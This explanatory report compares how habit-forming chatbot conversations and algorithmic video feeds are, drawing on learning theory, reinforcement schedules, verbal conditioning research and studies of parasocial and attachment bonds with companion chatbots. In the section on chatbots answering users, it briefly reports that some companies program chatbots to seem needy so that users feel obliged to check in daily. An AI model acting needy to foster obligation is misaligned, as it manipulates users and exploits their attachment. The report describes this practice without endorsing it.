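# Are chatbot conversations more habit-forming than social media feeds?

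## What is being compared, and what "habit-forming" means

A social media feed is a stream of posts or videos that a user scrolls through. On the largest platforms, software selects and orders the stream for each person, usually by predicting what will keep that person watching. This is usually called an algorithmic feed. A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

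Critics have called both products addictive. Psychologists have had well over a decade to study whether this is true of social media, but much less time to study chatbots. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) searched two large databases in July 2025 for peer-reviewed studies of problematic AI use for *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, and ended up with 37, the oldest from 2023. No published study appears to have given the same people the same test on both products. Anyone who wants to know which forms the stronger habit therefore has to compare findings from different groups of people and be clear about what each finding measured.

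### One minute on a feed, one minute with a chatbot

TikTok is the model for most short-video feeds. *SILC* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on cheaper ways to deliver short videos, describes how it works. The user opens the app and sees a video chosen by the software, which repeats until the user swipes up for the next one. Even a skipped video shows for at least a moment during the swipe. TikTok's server gives the app a list of about 30 videos, and the app downloads the next four while the current one plays. When five to ten remain on the list, the app requests a new list in the background, so on a good connection the user never waits for a video or reaches the end of the feed. Instagram and YouTube use similar lists for their short videos.

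The median video in the *SILC* data ran for 23 seconds, so a viewer who watched every video to the end would see two or three a minute. But *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), which used older data, found that most users finished only 20% to 60% of their videos. A typical minute might therefore include three or four videos, of which the viewer finishes one or two. The reward is a clip that amuses, informs or moves the viewer, who can't tell beforehand which swipe will bring one. The delay is close to zero, and the only effort is a movement of the thumb. The obvious place to stop is the end of a video, but the same clip then starts again, and a new one is a swipe away.

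In a minute with a chatbot, by contrast, the user has to think of something to say and type or speak it. A reply starts to appear within seconds, and it is contingent, meaning that it depends on what the user just said. The user reads it and perhaps writes back. The minute may hold one exchange, or two or three if the messages are short. The reward might be an answer, a finished paragraph, some sympathy or the next turn in a story. Nearly every message brings some such response, though not always a good one.

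Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and traced the users' dependence to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. Using a chatbot takes less effort than writing an essay oneself or finding a friend to talk to late at night, but considerably more than swiping through a feed. The chatbot also gives users a clearer place to stop, because in the basic design nothing happens after a reply until the user writes again. That pause is weaker when the reply ends with a question, or when the conversation has no natural end, as in a friendship or role-play. Someone who wants a letter drafted can stop once it is written.

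Scrolling a feed takes almost no effort and brings frequent but uneven rewards, while using a chatbot takes more effort and brings replies that fit the user's request. Learning theory deals with the rules that link actions to rewards, so it can help predict which arrangement should keep people engaged longer.

### Companions, assistants, friends and strangers

"Chatbot" covers at least two kinds of product. Companies build companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or role-play. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, handle many tasks, and some people also use them for company.

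Companionship and other uses of chatbots can overlap within a user as well as within a product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed chatbot users twice, found that the same person often used chatbots for both, so its second survey measured each use separately. Dagnino and colleagues also warn that people who take up a chatbot for practical reasons may become emotionally engaged without noticing. This shift may not be typical, though. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but their median answer on whether they used them to manage their feelings was only 2 on a five-point scale. A result from devoted Replika users is therefore weak evidence about a student who no longer feels able to write an essay without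 ChatGPT, and vice versa.

"Social media" also needs defining, because it covers both interaction with friends, through messages, comments and likes, and videos from strangers, which software selects because it predicts the user will watch them. *The Emotional Reinforcement Mechanism of and Phased Intervention Strategies for Social Media* contrasts people who keep checking WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, for news of their friends with people who browse TikTok or Instagram endlessly.

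In the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the judge's *Memorandum Opinion* held that the distinction between social networking and social media had broken down. According to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*, the court found that by 2025 people spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends, which short videos from strangers had displaced.

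Older studies of Facebook, from the years when friends' updates filled the page, examined a product that has largely disappeared. Friends' comments also complicate the contrast with chatbots. A comment on a user's photograph responds to something the user did, so in that respect it is more like a chatbot's answer than a stranger's video. This report mainly compares chatbots with the algorithmic feed, because that is where users now spend their time.

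### Habit, liking, wanting, attachment, dependence, addiction

A man who stops at the same café every evening on his way home from work could be doing so for several quite different reasons.

A habit is an action that a familiar cue sets off with little thought. *Pro-environmental habits* lists repetition, automatic response and a stable context as three ingredients on which psychologists broadly agree. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, illustrate the automatic response with an old anecdote. A smoker was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Finishing food had always been his cue to light up, and he had done it without noticing.

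Many researchers add the condition that a habit continues even when its result has lost its value. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* gives the example of someone who keeps eating biscuits that have gone stale. In a well-known experiment, people who often ate popcorn in cinemas kept eating it when it was stale, while people who rarely ate it there stopped. This looks like habit, but *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that a film without popcorn may have felt incomplete to the regulars, so even bad popcorn served a purpose. Similarly, someone who keeps scrolling through a dull feed may be acting out of habit, or may be using the videos to put off sleep, which even dull ones can do.

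The man at the café may simply enjoy the coffee, which is liking. Or he may think about it all afternoon and hurry there, even though it has disappointed him for months. That is wanting, the drive to seek an experience regardless of the pleasure it gives. Robinson and Berridge built their theory of drug addiction on this distinction. In the early animal experiments, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions no longer sought food at all, but they still licked their lips, a sign of liking, when an experimenter put something sweet in their mouths. The theory holds that in addiction, wanting grows out of proportion to liking, though pleasure need not disappear. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking stayed high and stable.

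Perhaps he comes for the owner, who listens to him. If he looks for her after a bad day, misses her when she is on holiday and finds the café next door no substitute, the better word is attachment, a bond with a particular figure. A chatbot with a name and a steady manner might be such a figure. A feed of strangers' videos offers no single one, though it may include performers viewers feel close to.

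"Dependence" is the most confusing of these terms. Dagnino and colleagues found that researchers on AI use apply it to compulsive use, handing over one's thinking, and emotional need, often without saying which they mean. One study scored agreement with "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" together, as though both measured the same thing. The young adults whom Milton and colleagues questioned meant something else: constantly using AI for efficiency and delegating work to it that they could have done themselves. Those who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. The plainest meaning is the most useful here: a person depends on a product when doing without it has become hard, whatever the reason.

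None of this necessarily harms the man. His visits become problematic use when he has trouble controlling them and they damage other parts of his life. For example, he might keep missing dinner with his children despite having resolved several times to go straight home. If he comes for the slot machine in the corner and keeps playing while his savings run out, he may have a behavioural addiction, a disorder in which someone compulsively pursues an activity despite serious harm. Gambling is the standard example. Psychiatrists have not agreed that social media use can amount to such a disorder, and chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis either.

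A person's belief that they are addicted isn't enough to show that they are. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, one student called herself addicted because she constantly worried about keeping her phone charged. Addiction is also more than a very strong habit. People act on habits without thought, but Robinson and Berridge point out that people with a drug addiction often show great ingenuity in finding money and a seller.

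### Why hours alone don't answer the question

Hours of use are a poor measure of how habit-forming something is. In *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic*, Zsila, Bognár and Shabahang (2026) surveyed 807 Hungarian adults, weighting the sample to match the country's population. They asked how long people spent on social media and how often they had symptoms such as a growing urge to use it or failed attempts to cut back. People averaged just under two hours a day, and in the statistical model, time and symptoms were effectively uncorrelated (0.02). People with more depression, anxiety and stress reported more symptoms, but not more hours.

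People in that survey estimated their own hours in broad bands, and such rough measurement can hide a real link between hours and symptoms. Other studies have found weak or moderate links. Even a moderate link would leave many heavy users without symptoms and some light users with them. Hours could well be a less reliable sign of symptoms with chatbots, since a programmer may use an assistant all working day because the job requires it.

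### Four tests

"More habit-forming" can mean at least four things that researchers are able to measure.

1. How much and how regularly people use the product. This is the easiest to record. The 100 TikTok users who gave Masood and colleagues their viewing histories saw an average of 332 videos a day, though they were volunteers who used the app regularly. Regularity is more telling than volume, because a habit needs a recurring cue.
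2. Whether use outlasts a break or a fall in reward. This is the stale popcorn test, moved into ordinary life. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) applied a version of it, assigning people either a companion chatbot or word games as a daily task for 21 days and asking four weeks later whether they had carried on. Ongoing use was more common with the word games, at 65% against 43%.
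3. Whether wanting exceeds liking. A researcher has to measure the pull and the pleasure separately, and a questionnaire that asks only how much people enjoy a product can't do it.
4. Whether people try to cut down and fail. In *Social Networking Addiction Among Hong Kong University Students*, 44.9% of the students had tried to spend less time on social media and failed, about twice the 21.5% whom the survey classed as addicted. Failure to cut down is thus a good deal more common than addiction, even by a questionnaire's standard. The test also misses anyone who has never wanted to stop, and a user who is happy with a chatbot companion may never try.

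The second test is closest to what psychologists mean by habit, while the third and fourth are closer to addiction. One product can score higher than another on some tests and lower on others. For example, someone might spend two hours a day on a feed and hardly think about it after a week without it, while someone else might spend only twenty minutes a day with a companion chatbot but go back to it after every attempt to stop.

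## What learning theory predicts for feeds and for chatbots

How long people keep doing something after the rewards stop depends partly on how regularly the rewards came. Psychologists learned this from animals. Around 1930, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner was giving rats a food pellet every time they pressed a bar. When he was running short of pellets, he began to reward only some of the presses, and to his surprise the rats pressed more.

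A reinforcement schedule is the rule that decides which actions earn a reward. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, described the effects of many such rules, mostly on pigeons pecking a key for food, using some 70,000 hours of recordings. Under continuous reinforcement, every peck brings food. Under a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of pecks, such as every hundredth. Under a variable-ratio schedule, the number varies around an average, so the bird can't know which peck will bring food. Under an interval schedule, the first peck after a period of time, such as five minutes, brings food, and earlier pecks bring nothing. When pecks stop bringing food altogether, the bird pecks less and less, which psychologists call extinction.

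Animals and people are slower to learn an action that is rewarded only some of the time, but they keep doing it for longer after the rewards stop, according to Macmillan's teaching unit *Schedules of Reinforcement*. The open textbook chapter *Reinforcement schedules* notes that under continuous reinforcement, where the action is rewarded every time, the rewards have to keep coming for the action to continue. In an extreme case, Ferster and Skinner described how a bird moved straight from continuous reinforcement to a large fixed ratio, where food comes only after a large set number of pecks, might give up before it earned any food.

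### Why occasional rewards are harder to give up on

One common explanation of the animal findings is that the less regular the rewards were, the longer it takes to notice that they have stopped. Someone who gets nothing from a vending machine may try once more before walking away. A slot machine player who gets nothing learns very little, because most plays end that way even when the machine is working.

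Suppose one swipe in ten, at random, brings a video the viewer enjoys. The chance of a run of misses is then 0.9 raised to the power of the number of misses, which is 5.2% for 28 misses and 4.7% for 29. A viewer who wanted less than a 5% chance of mistaking bad luck for the end of the good videos would therefore have to see 29 poor ones in a row. Now suppose 95% of messages to a chatbot bring a satisfying reply. One miss has a 5% chance and two in a row have a 0.25% chance, so a user applying the same threshold could conclude after two misses that the good replies had ended.

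Rarity explains only part of the gap. If exactly every tenth swipe paid off, as on a fixed-ratio schedule, ten misses in a row would show that the rewards had stopped. The other 19 of the 29 misses are needed because the user can't predict which swipe will pay off.

Pigeons don't calculate probabilities, and most people don't while scrolling, so the arithmetic shows only how soon there is something to notice. It also covers minutes rather than weeks, since 29 swipes take seven to ten minutes at three or four videos a minute.

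### Which schedule fits which product

A feed loosely resembles a variable-ratio schedule, since any swipe may bring a good video and the viewer can't tell which one will. But the software keeps changing its selection in response to what the viewer watches. That makes a feed a little like what Ferster and Skinner called an adjusting schedule, where the requirement changes after each reward according to how the animal has just behaved. The one-in-ten figure is also only an illustration. Most TikTok users in the viewing records described earlier finished between 20% and 60% of their videos. If finishing a video counts as a reward, the number of misses needed falls from 29 to between 14 and four.

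A chatbot answers nearly every message, which would be close to continuous reinforcement if every answer were a reward. Someone who wants working code is rewarded only when the code runs. If half the replies achieve that, it takes five failures in a row before the user has reason to suspect that something has changed. Someone who wants company may find almost any friendly reply rewarding. On this reasoning, companion apps come closer to continuous reinforcement than general-purpose assistants working on hard tasks. This is an inference from the definitions, as no published study appears to have measured which reinforcement schedule a chatbot's replies follow.

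Taken at face value, the theory predicts that people will take to chatbots quickly and drop them quickly if the replies turn bad, while feeds will be slower to catch on and slower to lose their hold. Verplanck (1992), in *Verbal concept "mediators" as simple operants*, observed that a rat usually needs only one rewarded press before it presses again at close to its later pace, and that further rewards mainly keep it pressing. An adult learns to swipe or to type a question about as fast, so the prediction about learning hardly matters compared with the one about extinction.

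That prediction depends on what counts as one action. If the action is a swipe, rewards are scarce. But people also decide whether to open the app, and if each video has a one in ten chance of being good, a session of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one good video. If one is enough to make the session worthwhile, opening TikTok is rewarded almost every time, just as opening ChatGPT is. The variable-ratio argument therefore explains why someone keeps scrolling better than it explains why they open the app again later.

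Extinction also requires a person to keep acting without being rewarded. Someone who deletes TikTok for a month makes no unrewarded swipes, so they may come back expecting good videos as much as ever. Chatbot users don't go through extinction either while the replies stay good. Learning theory predicts fast extinction only once the replies get worse or stop, so people could still use a chatbot heavily for years before then.

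### Delay, effort, satiation and second tries

How strongly a reward holds someone depends on its delay as well as its schedule. Ferster and Skinner described conditioning as the effect of food that follows an action immediately. Feeds and chatbots both reward people almost that quickly, so delay gives the feed only a small advantage. Some of what people want from a chatbot arrives later. For example, a student who uses one for an essay may wait a week for the mark.

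Feeds and chatbots differ more clearly in the effort they require. Ferster and Skinner chose pecking because a pigeon can do it easily, quickly and for a long time without tiring. People can swipe through a feed in much the same way. Writing a message usually takes more effort, although a user deep in a role-play may need to type only "go on".

Satiation also weakens rewards. The experimenters kept most of their animals below normal weight because food is a poor reward for a pigeon that has already eaten its fill. A person who needed a letter from a chatbot has had enough once it is written. *Variable Rewards*, an essay for product designers, similarly describes how people struggle to stop checking email while unopened messages might hold something interesting, then lose interest once they have opened them all. A feed has no last item, so the viewer has to stop out of boredom, tiredness or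 resolve. Companionship is probably closer to the feed than to the letter, since a person who was lonely last night may well be lonely again tonight.

The strongest objection to the prediction of fast extinction is that a chatbot user can explain what was wrong with a poor reply and often get a better one, while a viewer can only swipe past a dull video. After two poor replies in a row, the user may decide that the request was unclear and rewrite it rather than leave. This resembles a small fixed-ratio schedule, in which a reward takes two or three actions instead of one. Ferster and Skinner found that small fixed ratios could keep an animal working at a steady pace for hundreds of hours. A person who has learned that persistence is rewarded may tolerate many more than two bad replies.

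### A model of how quickly people act

Schedules specify when rewards arrive. A newer model calculates how long an animal should wait between actions, given the average reward available. *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* recounts that the neuroscientist Yael Niv developed the model to explain the behaviour of rodents that could press a lever as often as they liked.

In this model, waiting and hurrying both have a cost. Acting in quick succession takes effort, so the model sets the effort cost at C/t, where t is the time between actions and C measures how tiring the action is. Waiting means missing rewards, and that cost is R × t, where R is the average rate of reward. The total is C/t + R × t. It is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −C/t² + R = 0, which gives

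t = √(C/R).

Suppose the effort C is 36 and the reward rate R is 1, with time in hours. For someone who acts every six hours, effort and missed rewards are 6 each, for a total of 12. The total rises to 15 if they act every three hours or every twelve. Quadrupling the reward rate halves the best wait to three hours, while quadrupling the effort doubles it to twelve.

Because a swipe takes so little effort, the model predicts rapid swiping even when the videos are only fairly good. Messages to a chatbot take more effort, so the replies have to be more rewarding to produce the same pace. The formula doesn't include unpredictability. People should use two products at the same pace if both take the same effort and give the same average reward, even if one rewards them reliably and the other by chance. Rapid use by itself is therefore no evidence that uncertainty drives it, though this doesn't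 refute the variable-ratio argument, which is mainly about persistence after the rewards stop.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of the model on more than a million posts by over 4,000 people who shared pictures and received likes. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014. The others posted on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

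In Lindström and colleagues' version, users don't know the best delay between posts and have to find it by trial and error. If someone waits longer than last time and the result is worse than usual, the next wait tends to be shorter. The researchers fitted this model to each user and compared it with a simpler one in which people post at their own steady pace regardless of how many likes they get. The learning model did better for about 70% of the Instagram users.

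People also posted sooner when they were getting likes at a rate that was high for them. The gaps between posts were about eight hours (18%) shorter on Instagram and 8% to 18% shorter on the forums. These effects are modest. Across the four sites, a 1% rise in the reward rate went with gaps 0.18% to 0.41% shorter, while the square-root formula alone would give about 0.5%.

Records like these can't prove that the likes caused the change, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes and gave them likes that appeared to come from other users. Each post received up to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People took about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This supports the idea that likes affect how quickly people post, but the effect was small given that the average number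 of likes differed more than threefold.

Users also varied a good deal in how they responded to likes. When Lindström and colleagues sorted them into four groups, one group barely responded. Instagram users with many followers seemed to find each like less rewarding.

All of this concerns posting for likes, and the records contain no information about scrolling. Lindström and colleagues noted that their data don't directly show whether intense use is addictive, and they never withheld likes to see how long people would keep posting.

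Posting a picture is in one respect more like writing to a chatbot than like swiping through a feed, because the person makes something and gets a response to it. A chatbot responds in seconds instead of hours. So if the study supports a reward-learning account of either product, it arguably does so for chatbots at least as much as for feeds. A direct test would need records of when chatbot users write and how much they value each reply.

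### Approval as a reward in conversation

A chatbot's rewards are mostly words, and psychologists had shown by the 1950s that a listener's words can change what a speaker says. Greenspoon (1955) reported the best-known experiment in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses*. He asked people to say words in any order they liked and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They said more plural nouns than a comparison group who heard no murmur.

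In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, Verplanck tested the method in ordinary conversation. Seventeen of his students tried it on 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who didn't know they were in an experiment. The conversations took place in student rooms and restaurants, and once over the telephone, on topics ranging from Marxism to the pianist Liberace.

With 17 of the speakers, the student only counted statements for the first ten minutes, noting which ones opened with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe". The student then agreed with every opinion or repeated it in other words for ten minutes, and for the last ten either disagreed with each opinion or stopped responding. Opinions made up 32% of the typical speaker's statements in the first period, 56% in the second and 33% in the third. With the other seven speakers, the order was approval, silence and approval again,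 and the share of opinions fell during the silence and rose when approval resumed. All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions under approval, and 21 gave a smaller share once it stopped.

Speakers expressed more opinions when they had approval, but they talked at about the same rate. If this carries over to chatbots, an agreeable one might influence what its users talk about without making them talk more. Seven speakers fell silent or left within ten minutes of the student beginning to disagree with or ignore them. That looks like the fast extinction expected after continuous reinforcement, but Verplanck had no group whose listeners approved of only some opinions, so he couldn't show that occasional approval would have kept people talking longer. The students also knew what the experiment was for and did their own counting, nearly always without a tape recorder.

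Researchers soon began a long dispute over whether speakers have to realise what is going on. Greenspoon's analysis excluded anyone who saw the connection between the murmur and the plural nouns. But *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, a follow-up at Harvard, reported that 12 of the 14 students questioned after its first experiment had noticed the experimenter's signal, although only six could name the kind of word that produced it. Some changed what they said without being able to report either the signal or the kind of word.

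Dixon (1966) reviewed the arguments in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*. When the psychologist Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment, nobody worked out that plural nouns were the target, but eleven people thought the murmur rewarded them for staying within one category. Someone who does that by going from apples to pears to plums is also saying plurals. The people with this nearly correct theory changed their speech the most, while those with no theory did no better than the comparison group. Dulany concluded that the speakers were solving a problem rather than responding automatically.

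Other researchers found that speakers who seemed unaware in a short interview turned out to be aware in a longer one. Critics replied that the questions might lead people to work out the rule afterwards. Dixon and a colleague tried to avoid this problem by giving some speakers a difficult colour-naming task between trials, to stop them forming theories. These speakers learned as much as the others, but their learning was no longer correlated with awareness. However, *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* used a new test of awareness instead of interviews and found that only aware speakers changed. Verplanck called the idea of awareness "an explanatory dead end".

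More recent experiments on a related question have also produced conflicting results. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found that people could learn which cues led to money without consciously seeing them, as long as they were attending to the right place. But in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, people who did not consciously see the cues failed to learn.

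The dispute matters for chatbots because it affects whether their use should be called a habit. Approval changed what many of the speakers said, but the experiments gave conflicting results on whether it worked on those who had no idea what was being rewarded. If Dulany was right, a user who drifts towards subjects that get a warm response has some idea of what works and is choosing it, which is closer to learning how to get on with a new acquaintance than to an automatic act like lighting a cigarette without noticing.

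### Unpredictable reward and addiction

An action can resist extinction without being an addiction, but Clark and Zack (2023) suggest in *Engineered highs* that frequent, variable reward may be a precondition of behavioural addiction.

Clark and Zack start with theories of drug addiction like that of Robinson and Berridge, in which the sights and places that go with a drug come to trigger wanting, and the drug strengthens this effect by acting directly on dopamine. Gambling involves no drug, but Clark and Zack point to the unpredictability of the winnings, which also affects dopamine signalling and so may allow a similar kind of learning. *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* (Zack, St. George and Clark, 2020) had already linked gambling addiction to the way dopamine signals uncertainty.

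They then extend the argument to other digital products, including social media, where endless scrolling and personal recommendations add new kinds of variation. The uncertainty should affect people more strongly the sooner they learn the outcome and the more often they repeat the cycle. On short-video feeds, people learn the outcome of each swipe within seconds and swipe again almost at once.

This argument is theoretical. Even if it is right, the precondition it identifies is not enough to cause addiction, since many people scroll through unpredictable videos every day without becoming addicted. Laboratory tests of TikTok provide more direct evidence on whether feeds produce the excessive wanting that the theory describes.

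The argument suggests that a reliably kind chatbot companion should be unlikely to cause a behavioural addiction, even in someone very attached to it. Clear cases of addiction to such a companion would count against the theory. But Clark and Zack mean uncertainty as the person experiences it, so it would be easy to defend the theory by finding some uncertainty after the event. A role-play user, for example, can be certain of getting a reply and still have no idea what the character will do next. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure how unpredictable users find the replies before seeing who develops problems.

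### How far the slot-machine comparison goes

The popular version of this argument is that social media works like a slot machine. IHPI's *Social media copies gambling methods 'to create psychological cravings'* quotes several people who have made the comparison, though their views are informed opinions rather than measurements. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, likened refreshing a feed to pulling a lever and getting either a prize or nothing. Natasha Schüll, who wrote a book on slot machines, described users caught in "ludic loops", cycles of uncertainty, anticipation and feedback. Mark Griffiths, a professor of behavioural addiction, thought variable rewards were the key to why people keep checking their screens.

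The slot machine comparison fits the act of scrolling well. A swipe, like a pull of the lever, is quick and easy, its result is uncertain, and another can follow immediately. Neither activity has a natural end. A run of bad results is weak evidence that the next one will be bad, so 29 dull videos might not put someone off.

The slot machine comparison works less well for checking notifications. Each pull of a slot machine is another chance to win, so more pulls bring more wins on average. Checking notifications is closer to an interval schedule, because likes and messages arrive regardless of how often someone checks. Someone who looks ten times in an hour will find no more of them than someone who looks once at the end.

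Slot machines and feeds also have different stakes. A gambler loses money on most plays and may keep going to win it back. Someone who scrolls past a dull video loses a few seconds, and although the hours add up, there is no money to win back. Money also stays useful however much a person wins, whereas people get tired of videos. And the feed's software is designed to adapt to each viewer's tastes, while a slot machine pays out by chance regardless of who is playing.

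The same article includes a claim that social media messages can activate the same brain mechanisms as cocaine. Lindström and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which likes and other social rewards engaged much the same mechanisms as rewards such as food and money, so an overlap with cocaine doesn't distinguish an addictive product from an ordinary pleasure.

For most chatbot use, the vending machine is the better comparison, because the user asks for something specific and usually gets roughly that. But some people request the same thing repeatedly, hoping for a better version, as when someone has a companion chatbot replay a romantic scene until it comes out right. Each request then takes little effort and quickly brings a result the user can't predict, much like swiping through a feed.

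## Research on attachment to media figures and to chatbots

Reinforcement schedules don't account for who provides the reward, which matters in a bond, such as the café visitor's with the owner. Psychologists have written about bonds with people on a screen since the 1950s, but most research on bonds with chatbots is only a few years old.

### Bonds with performers

Horton and Wohl (1956), in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, described the tie between audiences and radio or television performers as "intimacy at a distance". Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship. It is one-sided because the performer usually doesn't know a particular viewer exists. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*, a university reference page, describes someone who has watched the same news anchor for years. The viewer talks back to the screen, misses the anchor when the anchor is on vacation,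 trusts the anchor's account of events over a stranger's and may grieve when the anchor retires. Horton and Wohl worked from observation rather than experiments, so their essay can't show how common or strong such ties are.

The idea also applies to influencers. A follower may know about an influencer's home, pets and divorce in detail. Influencers sometimes answer comments, but one with a million followers can't answer most of them.

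Such a tie doesn't necessarily keep the follower on the feed. Software selects what comes next, so a favourite influencer may not appear for days. If the influencer posts on several platforms, the follower can delete one app and keep watching on another. A chatbot companion usually exists in a single app, so leaving the app means leaving the companion, although *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) describes users who exported their old conversations and tried to rebuild a lost companion on another platform.

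### When the figure answers

Chatbots reply to what their users tell them, while news anchors don't reply to viewers who talk to the screen. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) consider whether replying is enough to make a relationship. By the minimal definition in their field, two parties have a relationship if each one's actions affect the other. Chatbots and their users meet this definition, since the user's messages change the replies and the replies can change the user's mood and behaviour.

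In a close relationship, the influence also has to be strong, varied, frequent and long-lasting. Smith and colleagues find that chatbots can meet some of these conditions. Replika users talk with their companions about subjects from science to sex, and the relationships in one survey of 92 companion chatbot users had lasted about six months on average.

But the influence is lopsided, since some users have changed their habits on a chatbot's advice, while a user can change only what the chatbot says in conversation. Smith and colleagues also point out that a chatbot has no tangible needs for the user to meet. In human relationships, making sacrifices for a partner can bring people closer.

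*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users and found that some users felt Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to. According to Laestadius, this sets dependence on Replika apart from dependence on other technology. Smith and colleagues note that some companies program their chatbots to seem needy so that users feel obliged to check on them every day, an obligation people don't feel towards a stranger's video.

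A chatbot's effect on a user's habits depends more on what the user believes about its feelings than on whether it could have any, which philosophers still debate. Those beliefs can be complicated. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 ChatGPT and Replika users and 30 interviews, found people who were deeply attached to chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. Smith and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew "in the back of my head that she's an AI" and was happy with her anyway.

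Researchers have not agreed on whether "parasocial" is still the right word for attachment to chatbots. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way and non-reciprocal. Hartanto and colleagues kept "parasocial relationships" in the title of their systematic review of the benefits and risks, which Singapore Management University summarises. But in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) think companion AI blurs the boundary between parasocial and social relationships, because it converses with the user and adapts to them.

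People can get answers from a voice assistant without feeling that the relationship is mutual. In *Investigating user perceptions of commercial virtual assistants*, 18 of 26 voice assistant users reported no emotional attachment to their assistants. One participant called the relationship "very one sided" because the assistant responded to requests but could never check up on a user who was feeling sad. Companion apps can start conversations and ask how a user is feeling, so that objection applies less to them.

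A user's relationship with a chatbot is "parasocial" in the sense that only the user has needs and something to lose, but the term is misleading if it suggests that the user gets nothing back. Replies to what the user says are a large part of what makes a chatbot rewarding, and people watching a news anchor never get them.

### Four signs of attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between children and their caregivers. *AI in Psychotherapy* gives the four features of attachment in his 1969 definition. A toddler at a playground, for example, stays near her father (closeness), runs to him when she falls (safe haven), goes off to explore because he is there (secure base) and cries if he leaves (distress at separation).

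Closeness is easiest to find among chatbot users. Smith and colleagues cite a small survey in which 19 Replika users spent an average of two to three hours a day with the chatbot, although time spent isn't enough to show that they felt close to it.

There is better evidence that people use chatbots as a safe haven. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, in which about 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. Smith and colleagues cite a comparison of about four million messages to the chatbot SimSimi, half from its most active users and half from more casual ones. The most active users were more likely to write about depression, sadness and suicidal thoughts, while casual users were more likely to want entertainment. So some people do turn to chatbots when they are distressed, but it is less clear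 whether they want one particular chatbot or would be content with any that was available.

The evidence that chatbots act as a secure base is much weaker. Smith and colleagues quote a user who "blossomed" after meeting Replika and had begun doing things that once seemed frightening. They also describe people using chatbots to practise social skills or explore a sexual identity without fear of judgement. A secure base should make such behaviour possible, but these are individual accounts. A researcher would need to show that people take more risks elsewhere in their lives because they can return to the chatbot.

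There is more evidence for distress at separation. Researchers have measured it in a randomised trial, and users have described grief after a company changed or shut down their companion chatbot. Some people in the four-country survey also missed their chatbot after time away. At least a third reported one or more "attachment-related behaviours", but these included using polite language, which does not require attachment.

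Distress at losing access to a chatbot can also have little to do with an emotional bond. Dagnino and colleagues cite research describing a feeling of "incompleteness" in people who couldn't access AI, which some researchers interpret as emotional attachment. Yet someone who relies on an assistant for work might feel the same way about losing an internet connection, and would recover as soon as a comparable assistant became available.

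It matters whether users can accept a substitute for their chatbot. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* observes that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. It proposes studying whether trouble adapting to a replacement predicts lasting distress better than the strength of the user's bond with the original does.

The editorial also describes the AI Attachment Scale, a 15-item questionnaire that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 participants. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI. These are reasonable things to measure, but they don't match Bowlby's four features. Someone could score highly without using the chatbot as a secure base or being distressed by its absence.

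Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 51 peer-reviewed publications on people's engagement with conversational AI. Only 22 could provide direct evidence about the causes, correlates or effects of this engagement. Yan rated 16 of these as weaker causal evidence and six as moderate, and concluded that none supported a firm causal model. Yan also distinguishes attachment from dependence, using "dependence" only when people lose control of their use or it harms the rest of their lives.

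Yan's review has serious limits. Yan selected and classified the studies without a second person to check the decisions. Yan also did not keep complete search histories or records of duplicates, so other researchers can't repeat the search or find out what it missed.

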